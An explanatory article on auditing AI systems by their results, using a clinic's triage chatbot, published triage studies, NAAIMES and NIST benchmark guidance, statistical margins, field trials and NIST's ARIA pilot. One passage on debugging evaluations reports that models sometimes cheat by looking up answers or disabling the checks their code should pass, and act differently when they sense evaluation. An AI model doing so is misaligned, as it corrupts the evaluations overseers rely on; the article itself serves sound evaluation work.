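# Auditing AI systems by their results: benchmarks, best-practice criteria and performance in the field

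## What it means to audit an AI system by its results

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of whether the system behaves as it should. The auditor gives the system inputs and compares its outputs with what it should have produced. An audit that checks results, rather than how people built or managed the system, is called an outcome evaluation. The practice is young, and *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) traces it to social-science field experiments that measured discrimination. The law now requires some of these audits. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes New York City's Local Law 144, which makes providers of automated hiring tools commission independent measurements of how selection rates differ between demographic groups.

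### A triage chatbot

A general practice might put a chatbot on its website for triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers in text. If a patient with asthma writes that he is wheezing and has used his inhaler four times without relief, the chatbot might tell him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That reply is the system's output. The outcome is what happens to people or work because someone used the output. For example, the patient might wait and get worse, or he might ignore the advice and go to hospital.

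Best practice is what a field expects of its competent practitioners, as set down in guidelines, standards, law or expert agreement. An auditor turns it into criteria, which are stated requirements that a result either meets or fails, or meets to a measured degree. Most doctors would send a patient with a severe asthma attack to the emergency department at once, so one criterion for a clinic's chatbot is that it does the same. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases, with a fixed scoring method, that the auditor gives to both the chatbot and its competitors. Field performance is how the chatbot does with the clinic's own patients, in the clinic's own workflow. It can decline even if the clinic changes nothing, because the vendor updates the model or a flu season changes the mix of complaints. Such change is called drift.

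The asthma patient is closely based on a case from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). In that test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, recommended the 24-to-48-hour appointment in 28 of 32 trials.

### Process, output and outcome

An auditor can examine the clinic's chatbot at three points. A process audit checks whether the vendor documented its data, managed its risks and kept a human in charge. An output audit gives the chatbot cases and scores its replies. An outcome audit tracks what happens to the patients. Output and outcome audits both count as outcome evaluation in the broad sense because both examine results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes the same main distinction between process and results, separating broad audits of an organisation's governance from narrow ones that test a system's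 outputs.

A system can pass an audit of its developer's process and still perform poorly when its results are tested. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, its own benchmark for health AI, which includes emergency triage. A process auditor who asked whether the developer tests for emergencies could therefore have recorded a pass. Yet when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the tool, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%).

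A system's outputs are just as weak a guide to its outcomes. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed prospective studies of triage tools in working clinics. In one American study of a COVID-19 self-triage tool, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Those patients got no benefit from the advice if it was right and avoided an unnecessary visit if it was wrong, but a score based on the tool's outputs doesn't depend on whether patients follow them. The people using a tool can also reduce the effect of its errors. Harvey and colleagues cite research on a child-welfare screening tool whose racial bias appeared worse in audits of the tool than in actual decisions, because caseworkers followed it selectively.

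Evidence about patient outcomes is scarce, and much of what is presented as evidence that triage tools are safe is about their outputs. None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues found had assessed adverse events. The closest to such an assessment was a Finnish team's individual review of 21 critical cases, which found no patient whose safety had suffered.

### The four parts of an evaluation

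Every outcome evaluation needs a sample of cases, a criterion, a grader and a rule for pass or fail. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the chatbot stays the same.

The first thing to check in an audit is its sample. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 medical fields, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results or examination findings added. They ran all 60 vignettes under 16 variations of the patient's race, sex and circumstances, which gave 960 responses. But the 51.6% under-triage rate rests on four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool under-triaged none of 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate to about 17%. Both figures are correct for their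 own cases, but neither estimates the rate among people who use the product, because the cases were not drawn from those users.

To apply a criterion, an auditor needs a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct when outputs are scored. Here three physicians independently assigned each vignette one of four levels of urgency, working from 85 guideline citations, and for half the vignettes the key accepted two adjacent levels. Such a standard can be uncertain because clinicians can disagree about the right level. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians rated 112 psychiatric vignettes on a similar four-level scale, and two clinicians who read the same vignette agreed 63.1% of the time on average. When a chatbot's answer to such a vignette differs from the key, it may be wrong, or it may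 match the answer other clinicians would give.

The grader is the person or model that scores an output. Grading is trivial if the chatbot must reply with a single letter from A to D, but if it replies in prose, the grader has to decide which level an answer like "call us today, and go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" matches. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, re-ran the 60 vignettes on six other models and gave the prose answers to two LLM graders, which disagreed on 11.5% of them. For longer answers, graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria that each carry points, such as naming the danger sign or giving the right destination.

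An audit's result also depends on the scoring rule. One study in the Alamoudi review compared a Finnish symptom checker with triage nurses on 877 patients. The tool matched the nurse's triage level exactly in 53.7% of cases, but the same replies counted as "safe" in 97.6%, because the safety rule also accepted advice that was too cautious and some that was not cautious enough, as long as it did not send an urgent case away. This is why Bogen asks evaluators to fix the acceptable range before they run the test.

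### Reliability and two kinds of validity

A reliable system gives equivalent results across repeats, wordings, sites, versions and time when nothing relevant has changed. ChatGPT Health did not respond reliably to a 27-year-old who reported weeks of suicidal thoughts and had thought of taking pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood results, which did nothing to lower the risk.

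Reliability is not enough, though, because a chatbot that told everybody to go to hospital would be perfectly reliable. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent identical messages to their chatbots three times, the answers barely changed (an intraclass correlation of 0.971, where 1 is perfect agreement), but overall accuracy was only about 53%.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Medical Economics reported that OpenAI objected to the ChatGPT Health result because it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, which a single forced answer did not reflect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found one case that supports this objection. On an asthma scenario of their own, three models chose the letter for emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts, but all three recommended emergency care 25 times out of 25 when asked to answer in their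 own words. For those models, the test had measured how they pick letters rather than whether they recognise an emergency. The effect of format varies, however, so an auditor could not simply correct for it. Two other models scored 25 out of 25 in both formats, and across the original 60 vignettes, free-text versions did slightly worse than the original prompt, at 78.7% against 81.8%.

External validity is whether results found under test conditions hold under conditions of use. It fails most plainly when nobody uses the output. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a tool for predicting reoffending that judges rarely consult, so an audit of its scores reveals little about what happens to defendants. In primary care, the problem is a lack of evidence. *AI Triage in Primary Care*, a viewpoint article, sorts 22 published studies of AI-supported triage by setting. Nineteen used real patient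 data from emergency departments or hospitals, three used vignettes or interviews in primary care, and none used real patient data in primary care. The Alamoudi review, which searched more widely and up to November 2025, included four clinic studies, all of which tested older rule-based tools rather than LLMs.

Another requirement is objectivity, which means that irrelevant features and interested parties influence neither the outputs nor their grading. A chatbot would not be objective if it took chest pain less seriously because of the patient's surname, nor would a grader who gave their employer's product a higher score than it deserved.

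### Who audits, and with what access

What an auditor can find depends on what the auditor can see. White-box access reaches the model's internals and training data, grey-box access covers some documents and controlled tests, and black-box access stops at inputs and outputs. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, match these levels to the people who usually have them. Applied to the clinic's chatbot, the match looks like this:

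| Auditor | Usual access | What they could examine |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's internal team | White-box | Training data, internal safety tests, attempts to break the system |
| A hired third party | Grey-box | The vendor's documents and test methods, plus its own tests under agreed conditions |
| A regulator | Grey-box or white-box | Compliance with safety, privacy and consumer law, including logs |
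| Outside researchers and civil society | Black-box | Replies to cases of their own |
| Patients | Black-box | Failures they meet in ordinary use |

Black-box testing has practical limits. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they are based. Weilnhammer and colleagues could not repeat six missing trials because two of the models were no longer available on the service they used.

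Auditors can be more confident in their conclusions when they have deeper access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the leading AI developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also argue that testing a system in isolation misses risks that arise elsewhere in the company, such as those from weak information security or from unreleased models that staff use internally.

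An outcome audit needs the record of what happened to the asthma patient, which none of the three labels covers. The clinic and the hospital hold that record, and a vendor with complete white-box access to its own model may never see it.

In practice, the roles in an audit are not clearly separated. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of AI system audits, identified at least ten kinds of participant. Developers appeared in 46.6% of the documents and people described as auditors in 44.8%, but the documents often only implied who led the work.

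### Audit and assessment

Carrier and Brown (2021), writing for the nonprofit ForHumanity, argue in *Taxonomy* that "audit" should mean what it means in financial accounting. An independent, certified practitioner checks an end result against public rules written by a third party, and the system either complies with each rule or does not. The auditor works on behalf of the public, publishes a report and is liable for false assurance. An assessment is a private service to the client that may include advice on how to comply and produces no public report. If a rule requires all staff to complete a training course, for example, an auditor checks that they all did, while an assessor helps the company decide whether to hold the course online or in person. Carrier and Brown judged that most services on the market in 2021 were assessments at best by this standard.

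Bogen places assessments on a spectrum, whereas ForHumanity divides them sharply. Bogen's spectrum runs from exploratory inquiry, which looks for any harm, to a specific test of one metric against one threshold. Independence is a separate scale, so a company's own staff can run a very narrow test and outsiders can explore freely. A British government unit, RTAU (2021), likewise separates compliance assurance from open-ended risk assurance, which depends on judgement and does not strictly require independence. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term and "audit" for one type of it. The important distinction, whichever terms are used, is whether the criteria were set before the assessment began.

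The result of an audit also depends on who sets the criteria. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, distinguishes checking a developer's own claims from testing against independent criteria. The Finnish symptom checker would pass a check of the claim "97.6% safe" but fail a requirement to match the nurse nine times in ten.

Fixed criteria give an answer that people can act on and enforce. One commenter in NTIA's *independent evaluations* argued that if auditors are to be liable for false assurance, their questions should be as close as possible to yes or no. But fixed criteria miss anything that nobody thought to list. For example, the four-level triage scale could not record whether a crisis banner appeared. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed an odd pattern in the banner's appearances, wrote five more scenarios to investigate,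 and found that it appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. A clinic that had commissioned only the yes-or-no audit would have had a defensible triage score without learning that the banner was unreliable.

### Where auditors disagree

Auditors who accept all of these distinctions still differ on which evidence to trust. Some rely on fixed, standard benchmarks, others on tests with real users in real settings, and others on continuous checking after deployment. They disagree on four questions: how to choose criteria that measure quality, how to test whether outputs are consistent, how to test whether outputs and their grading are objective, and whether a benchmark score predicts performance in the field.

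## The case for fixed, standard benchmarks

Two government bodies have set out how and why to run standard benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) in July 2026. It is a manual for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, and it builds on AI 800-2, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI 800-2 is still an initial public draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 with a notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that invited comments until 31 March.

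Both guides cover automated benchmarks, in which software (often another LLM) scores the answers and no person judges them one by one.

### One test for every system

A clinic choosing between five triage chatbots would struggle to compare safety figures supplied by the vendors. Each vendor would have picked its own cases, and they might differ on whether an overcautious answer counts as correct. If the clinic gives all five chatbots the same cases, with the same grader and scoring rule, any difference in their scores comes from the chatbots or from chance.

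Other people can also repeat a fixed test. If a second laboratory runs the same items with the same settings and gets a very different score, one laboratory has probably made a mistake, and both can look for it. For this reason NAAIMES counts earlier published results as a point in a benchmark's favour. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible.

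A fixed benchmark is also easy to reuse. Experts have to set the reference answers, but testing another chatbot then takes only computing time and some checking. A clinic could rerun the test whenever its vendor updates the model. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources.

Developers can train their models on any test that anyone can rerun. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that scores models on data they have not seen, which should make the results more objective than those of public benchmarks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The first test areas are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Outsiders can't rerun a hidden test, though, so they have to trust that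 NIST ran it properly.

### From the objective to the report

An evaluator starts by writing down the test's purpose and what it should measure. The question should be specific enough to test, such as "Does the chatbot give an adult's first message the same urgency level as a panel of doctors would?" rather than "Is the chatbot safe?" The specific wording also makes clear that the test leaves out children and follow-up questions. The purpose also determines the metric. NAAIMES gives the example of a hiring tool. An employer who fears missing good candidates would measure recall, the share of good candidates that the tool selects, while one who mainly wants to screen out weak candidates would measure precision, the share of selected candidates who are good.

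The evaluator then looks for an existing benchmark that fits, reads some of its items and checks its difficulty. If all the leading models score near the maximum, the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer shows which is better.

The next step is the protocol, which fixes the items, the prompt wording, how the model is queried and how its answers are scored. NAAIMES regards preregistration as best practice, meaning that the evaluators agree on their experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before they get access to the model.

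A model may perform far below its ability if the evaluator words the prompt badly or leaves the settings at their defaults. Capability elicitation means finding prompts and settings that bring out the level of performance the evaluator wants to measure. In a test of whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, that level is the model's best, since an attacker would also try many prompts. For the clinic's chatbot, it is typical performance, because patients type whatever occurs to them. The choice can reverse a result, as it did in the asthma scenario that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested in two formats.

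An evaluator who tunes prompts by trying forty of them on the same items and reporting the best score has partly selected for luck. NAAIMES calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation and recommends splitting the items into three sets. The evaluator experiments by hand on two to five items, tunes on 70–80% of the items, and keeps the other 20–30% unseen until the final run. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

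The evaluator also has to record the settings. With more reasoning effort, a model works longer before answering, which generally raises both its score and the cost. The same model may perform differently at two hosting companies, for example because one has compressed it to save money. Answers can vary between runs even with the model's randomness set to zero.

The rule for combining repeated attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each item right on any attempt, and the evaluator gives it five attempts per item. Its average score is 60%. Its expected score is about 68% if an item counts as correct when at least three attempts succeed, and 99% if one success is enough, a rule known as pass@5. The average is the relevant figure for a patient who asks the clinic's chatbot once, because that patient gets only one attempt.

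When the protocol is ready, the evaluator runs a small subset of the test to catch bugs before paying for the full run. NAAIMES wants evaluators to keep complete logs of both the model and the grader, and to record the model version, the provider and every setting.

A test can be broken even when its average score looks plausible, so debugging involves reading transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. The model may have misread the instructions, refused to answer, or replied in a format the scoring software could not handle. It may have cheated, for example by finding the answers online or disabling the checks that its code was supposed to pass. Some models behave differently when the input contains signs that they are being evaluated, and the transcript doesn't always show this. The evaluator can also compare the score with the developer's figure, since a large gap may mean that the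 provider is running a degraded copy of the model.

The report should then give the score with its uncertainty. In *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets accuracy and its standard error as the minimum to report for tests with right-or-wrong answers. NIST also advises evaluators not to generalise beyond what the benchmark covers, according to Smith's (2026) summary of AI 800-2, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. A good score on adults' first messages does not establish that a chatbot can triage children.

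### Comparability, realism and cost

When evaluators fix the protocol, they have to weigh comparability, resemblance to real use, and cost. NAAIMES resolves part of this conflict by separating how answers are scored from how they are produced. Scoring must be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. But a score then depends partly on how much work the evaluator put into the prompt. A vendor's own team, which knows its model well, could get a higher score than an outsider from the same model.

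Realism also makes comparison harder. A clinic could replace standard vignettes with messages that read like those of its own patients, including spelling mistakes, but then it could not compare its score with published ones. Almost every improvement also costs money, whether it adds items, attempts or reasoning effort. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

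UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a way to set priorities suggested by France's evaluation institute. The evaluator works out which results would change the decision, starts with a light test, and tests in more depth only if the light test reveals something. For example, a clinic could use a standard benchmark to cut five chatbots to two, then pay for a more realistic test of those two.

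### How far chance can move a score

Suppose one of the chatbots answers 450 of 500 items correctly, a score of 90%. On a different 500 items of the same kind it would probably have scored slightly higher or lower. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the margin is about 2.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items:

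| Items in the final run | Margin around a score of 90% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 84.1% to 95.9% |
| 150 | ±4.8 points | 85.2% to 94.8% |
| 500 | ±2.6 points | 87.4% to 92.6% |
| 2,000 | ±1.3 points | 88.7% to 91.3% |

With the three-way split, an evaluator needs a much larger benchmark to get precise results. Keeping only 20–30% of a 500-item benchmark for the final run leaves 100 to 150 items and roughly doubles the margin of error. To report on 500 unseen items at that ratio, the evaluator would need a benchmark of about 1,700 to 2,500 items.

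The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, collected 960 responses from only 30 scenarios. If a chatbot tends to get every version of a scenario right or every version wrong, the effective sample size is much closer to 30 than to 960.

The 2.6-point margin is right only for a claim about questions in general. NIST's companion guide on statistics, AI 800-3, published in February 2026 and introduced in *New Report*, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy has a narrower interval because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Drawing on an evaluation of 22 LLMs, NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A vendor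 could then truthfully claim that its model scored higher on the benchmark, even though a clinic would have no good reason to expect better triage from it.

Having models attempt the same questions repeatedly reduces the margin of error only to the extent that it comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. The models in NIST's evaluation averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and logic puzzles. They answered each table problem more consistently than each logic puzzle, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. Extra money would therefore be relatively better spent on adding new table problems and on repeating the existing logic puzzles.

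A shared benchmark makes it easier to rank two systems with close scores, because the evaluator can compare them item by item and ignore the items on which they agree. Suppose a second chatbot gets 440 of 500 right, or 88%, which is 2 points behind the first. If the two had answered separate samples of questions, the margin of error on that difference would be 3.9 points, and the evaluator could not tell which was better. If they answer the same questions and differ on 30 items, with the first chatbot right on 20 and the second on 10, the margin falls to 2.1 points, which is still slightly too wide to show which is better. If they differ on only 14 items and the first is right on 12, the margin is 1.5 points and its lead is statistically significant. The two averages aren't enough for this calculation, which is a good reason to publish the results for each item.

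A pass mark of 90% has the same weakness. On a 500-item test, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 88% would pass about 9% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 92% would fail about 5% of the time. An auditor who wants more assurance could require the whole interval to lie above the mark, which takes 462 correct answers, or 92.4%. The chatbot with a true accuracy of 92% would then fail more than half the time. Before seeing the scores, the auditor has to decide which error is worse.

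### Testing the product instead of the model

Patients use a model only as part of a product, in which the vendor has added instructions, documents, filters and perhaps a tool for booking appointments. Critics argue that a benchmark score for the model may be a poor guide to that product, and one of the network's own members, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, agrees. Its paper *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that a good position on a leaderboard does not show that a product is fit for use, because the model may still fail once a developer adds data, filters and longer conversations. The errors also change with the product. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, whereas a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous one might pay out the wrong refund. In the ChatGPT Health test, the unreliable crisis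 banner was part of the product, so a test of the underlying model would probably have missed it.

The institute recommends recreating the conditions of use and testing the system there. Evaluators should access the system the same way its users do, with the same filters on. They should reproduce any memory of earlier sessions, since a patient's previous messages may affect the next reply. They should also imitate the external tools faithfully and isolate the test setup so that it can't affect live systems. For the clinic, evaluators would connect the chatbot to a copy of the booking system, so that test patients wouldn't take real appointments. The copy would sometimes return errors or fail to respond, as real systems do.

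The test cases have to suit the product too. The institute recommends listing the topics, failure types and user groups in advance and then choosing cases from each. The grader should check what the system did as well as what it wrote. If the chatbot tells a patient that it has booked an appointment, the grader checks that the booking exists. When a system has to follow a fixed sequence of steps, the grader can check the sequence. A more flexible system may reach the right result through different steps, so it makes more sense to check the final state.

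Such tests have no universal pass mark. The institute suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and judging the rest against an earlier version, a similar product or human performance. A clinic might treat delayed care for a severe asthma attack as unacceptable. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because zero failures in 128 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. The 128 responses in which ChatGPT Health missed no emergency leave more doubt, because many were variations on the same case.

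Rebuilding the product answers the complaint about missing components well, but it loses some of the appeal of benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute concedes that results from system tests depend heavily on context and are hard to compare across deployments. The clinic can still give its two finalists an identical test and repeat it after each update, but it can't compare the result with that of a hospital that uses different filters and a different booking system. The evaluator also still invents the patients in the test, and the institute regards monitoring after deployment as essential because a system's behaviour may shift as its users and surroundings change.

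### What automated benchmarks leave out

Automated benchmarks work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, according to Smith's summary of AI 800-2. They are less effective when the task is subjective, keeps changing or involves a person.

The NAAIMES manual excludes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than whether it can. It also excludes assessments of professional-level work, because they need experts in the field, and tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Much of the advice still applies to tests of agents, but they also involve questions about the agent's reliability and the software around it. The manual does not cover how to interpret results, so a clinic that follows every step will have a sound score but no guidance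 on whether 90%, for example, is good enough for its patients.

More generally, NAAIMES warns that automation may lead evaluators to measure qualities that software can easily score instead of the ones they care about. For example, software can easily check whether a chatbot chose the right urgency level, but not whether a frightened patient understood the advice. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It considers automated benchmarks especially useful for a baseline or a first screening, alongside periodic human review.

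NAAIMES also excludes human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. Software can't measure this from the model's answers alone. NIST released separate draft guidance on these studies on 24 November 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

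## The case for testing with real users in real settings

Supporters of field testing argue that results depend on who uses a system, for what purpose and in what setting, so the test has to include all of these. For example, a patient who writes to a clinic's chatbot about chest pain may forget to mention that it started yesterday. He may misread the reply, or show it to his daughter, who drives him to hospital whatever the chatbot recommends. An evaluator who writes the patient's messages in advance sees none of this.

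*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a system's first-order effects, which are its immediate outputs, and its second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of using it. For example, if patients stop phoning the nurse because a chatbot answers faster, that is a second-order effect. Benchmarks can measure first-order effects, but according to the paper, their biggest weakness is that they can't account for how people interpret outputs and act on them.

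In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators measure what matters to the people involved, using data like those the system will meet in practice. A test of a diagnostic tool, for example, might count hospital readmissions as well as correct diagnoses. Evaluators should also study the workflow, because the same output can affect decisions differently depending on how people use it. One nurse might weigh a chatbot's urgency level against other evidence, while another simply confirms it.

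Field tests are also harder to train for than published benchmarks because, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, nobody can easily anticipate the prompts of thousands of different testers.

### What each design can show

The safest design is silent running, which Jabbour and colleagues call a shadowing study. The chatbot would process the clinic's real messages and record an urgency level for each, while the nurse triaged patients as usual and nobody acted on the chatbot's answers. This would show how the chatbot handles the clinic's own mix of complaints, including misspelt and half-finished ones. It would not show how patients respond to the chatbot, and because a silent chatbot can't ask them follow-up questions, it would test only the chatbot's first reply.

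Validation at a new site tests whether a system that performed well in one place is still accurate when run, unchanged, on cases from a clinic that played no part in developing it. If accuracy falls, the cause may be different patients, different record-keeping or different standards for the right answer, so evaluators need to record all three. Success at one new clinic is encouraging but doesn't show that the system will work at others.

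In a study of observed use, researchers watch people use the system. Schwartz and colleagues want such studies to run over several sessions, days or weeks apart, because people adapt to a tool over time. Researchers should collect surveys and usage logs along with the system's outputs. Such a study can reveal that patients misunderstand "urgent" or give up halfway through. Without a comparison group, though, it can't show what the chatbot changed. If 5% of the chatbot's users end up in an emergency department within a week, the same share might have done so without it.

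In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by luck. Researchers can therefore attribute a large enough difference in outcomes to the tool. The trial measures the tool's average effect compared with the care that the participating clinics already provided, so the effect may be different elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that improves on an overloaded phone line might add nothing at a clinic where a nurse answers within a minute.

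### Randomising patients, clinicians or whole clinics

Suppose a hospital tests a triage tool by randomising patients, so that each doctor uses the tool for some patients and not for others. Doctors learn from the tool, and they apply what they learn to the patients they see without it. Say they misjudge the urgency of 10% of cases before they have ever used the tool and 6% when they use it. If half of that improvement carries over to the patients they see without the tool, the error rate in the comparison group falls to 8%, and the measured improvement is 2 percentage points instead of 4.

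Researchers therefore often randomise the doctors. Each doctor can then keep to one routine, and the trial tests the tool's direct effect, which is on the doctor's decisions. But a trial with 40 doctors and 2,000 patients has only 40 independent units to randomise, and one unusually careful doctor affects the results of 50 patients.

Even this separation fails if doctors discuss cases with each other or the tool is built into a practice's software. A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole practices instead. This design would also suit the clinic's website chatbot, which patients use before any clinician is involved.

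Cluster trials, which randomise whole practices, need many more patients than trials that randomise individuals, because patients of the same practice tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose 4% of patients now wait too long for care and researchers hope to halve that. If they randomise individual patients, they need about 1,140 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If they randomise practices, they need 1 + (m − 1) × ICC times as many, where m is the number of patients per practice and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar outcomes are within a practice. With 50 patients per practice and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 3,900 patients from 79 practices.

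### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme has tried to combine scripted tests with tests involving people. In the pilot, NIST tested seven applications from five organisations in three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST AI 700-2, November 2025).

Each scenario was a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect dietary needs, which stood in for avoiding risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder, a travel-planning task, tested whether it would confidently state falsehoods. An application could also break the rules by withholding information it was allowed to share, so it could not avoid violations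 by refusing every request.

NIST tested at three levels. Model testing used three fixed prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the application fail, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people planned a meal or a trip, or asked about a TV show, based on their own needs, and chatted for as long as they liked. Afterwards they rated the information and said how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the show.

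Seven annotators then judged the conversations, making 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Among 964 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, NIST (2025) counted 185 violations, 445 passes and 111 cases in which the annotator could not tell. In the rest, an earlier answer had ruled the question out or left it open.

The field tests were more realistic than scripted tests but less realistic than ordinary use. NIST described the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions" in its plan for the pilot. The testers worked on assigned tasks, and researchers asked them whether they would cook the meal but did not check whether they did.

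### How the scoring tree works

NIST combined the results into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is meant to show how well an application maintains its performance across real situations and users' expectations. CoRIx uses a measurement tree, a method that Greenberg, Hall and colleagues set out formally in *Branching Out* (2025). The leaves are individual data points, and each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it, using a rule the evaluator chooses.

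The overall score depends on how the evaluator groups the data points and on the rule for combining them. For example, if four data points have the values 1, 3, 2 and 2 and the evaluator averages at each step, the groups (1, 3) and (2, 2) both score 2, and so does the whole. The groups (1) and (3, 2, 2) score 1 and 2.33, and the whole scores 1.67. If the evaluator takes the maximum at each step instead, the whole scores 3 with either grouping.

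CoRIx converts all answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher means riskier. NIST published full trees for three of the pilot's combinations of application and task:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV application | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

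Each application's total is its worst result from the three testing levels, and that result came from a different level for each application. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

The meal planner's model-testing score of 6.30 is the average of the annotators' scores on five questions (9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95). For its field-testing score of 2.80, CoRIx averages the annotators' mean score on seven questions, 3.56, with the median of the testers' own ratings on five questions, 2.03 (the ratings were 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59).

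Taking the worst level prevents a good result in one kind of test from hiding a bad result in another. If CoRIx had averaged the three levels, the meal planner's total would have been 4.16 instead of 6.30. But the total also doesn't reflect changes at the other levels. The meal planner's field-testing risk could double to 5.60 without changing its total. This is a good reason to publish the whole tree. NIST's Mark Przybocki said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance.

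Greenberg and colleagues also define when one tree ranks below another. Both must have the same structure and rules, and the first must score no higher than the second at any node. If one triage chatbot did better in red teaming and another did better with patients, this method would not rank them, and the clinic would have to decide which result mattered more.

### Why field and scripted scores differed

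The meal planner looked much riskier in model testing than in field testing, while the TV application looked riskier in field testing. The headline scores exaggerate the second difference, because field testing included ratings and questions that model testing lacked. A fairer comparison uses only the five questions that annotators answered at both levels. For the meal planner, the scores were:

| Annotators' question | Model testing | Field testing |
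|---|---|---|
| Basic functionality | 9.00 | 1.88 |
| Response quality | 7.00 | 2.92 |
| Rule violations | 5.33 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 4.24 | 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 5.95 | 1.79 |
| Average | 6.30 | 2.84 |

The meal planner's gap between model testing and field testing therefore remains. Most of the TV application's gap disappears on the same five questions, where it averaged 2.29 in model testing and 2.88 in field testing.

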